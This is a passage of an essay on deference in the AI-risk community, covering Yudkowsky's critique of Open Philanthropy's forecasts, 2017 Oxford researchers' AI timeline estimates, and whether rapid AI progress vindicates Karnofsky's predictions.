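Most critics of deference thought it had made people too confident that AI was coming soon. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued instead that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had overestimated how long advanced AI would take to arrive, underestimated the chance of catastrophe, and used their money and prestige to promote those views over better ones.

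Yudkowsky's main examples were two reports that Karnofsky also relied on. Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI estimated a risk of about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Yudkowsky considers that method misleading because splitting a claim into many stages tends to produce a very small number. For example, six stages at 60% each give less than 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the two reports represented the foundation's outlook and that MIRI, which he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to reflect them.

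Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong, but said that evidence of internal debate would not be enough. He wanted to know whether anyone who predicted earlier dates or greater danger had been able to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT. That is a useful standard for judging the charge of deference generally, since a foundation can tolerate many opinions in conversation and still base its grants on one.

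One reply undermined his claim about Oxford. In 2017, eight people, including many well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, had each drawn a curve showing when they expected human-level AI, without seeing one another's answers. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The forecasts differed widely, and six of the eight people expected human-level AI well before Cotra's later median. Their answers were private and had much less influence than her long public report, so someone who read only what was published in 2021 would not have known how many insiders expected AI sooner.

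*What just happened?*, a 2026 history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, is unusually frank about the pressure to conform, though it concerns AI companies rather than Karnofsky's essays. The researcher describes an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" among those working on alignment. On rereading an old post that criticized the community's attitude to AI companies, the researcher found that they had voted strongly against it, probably out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. Neither the researcher nor the scholars who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp needed instructions from a company or funder to act as they did.

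### What rapid progress proves

AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that transformative AI this century now looks much more likely. People who dismissed Karnofsky's forecast as science fiction should now admit that he was closer to the truth than they were. That doesn't mean his readers had good reasons to believe him. Most of the dozen people who repeated Hassabis's prediction in 2018 could not explain why it was right, although all of them were right too.

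AI progress that matched Karnofsky's forecast would not show that people had good grounds for believing it, because careful study of the reports and uncritical trust in him both led to the same forecast. It would be more informative to look at cases where the published reports conflicted with the evidence and see who noticed.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In 2017, a group of Oxford staff had given advanced AI at least an even chance by 2035. If transformative AI does arrive by 2036, the Oxford forecast will have been much better, having assigned it roughly five times the probability. People who deferred to the biological anchors forecast would have been right to take AI seriously, but they would have had less time to prepare than they expected.

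People who worried about AI also helped to cause the progress, so it is not a fully independent test of their forecasts. *What just happened?* describes how Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI developed methods for training language models on human feedback, which were used in ChatGPT. Dario Amodei pushed to build larger models partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. The progress confirms the forecasts, but it does not show that AI would have advanced as quickly without the people who made them.

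Even if transformative AI were certain, much of the thesis would remain uncertain. Karnofsky's estimate of 15–30% started from a two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. Raising that to 100% while keeping his other guesses gives a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and a 25% chance that their successors also create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Better AI models provide little evidence about the guess that such a civilization would be stable, because they don't show whether a society can preserve its values for billions of years.
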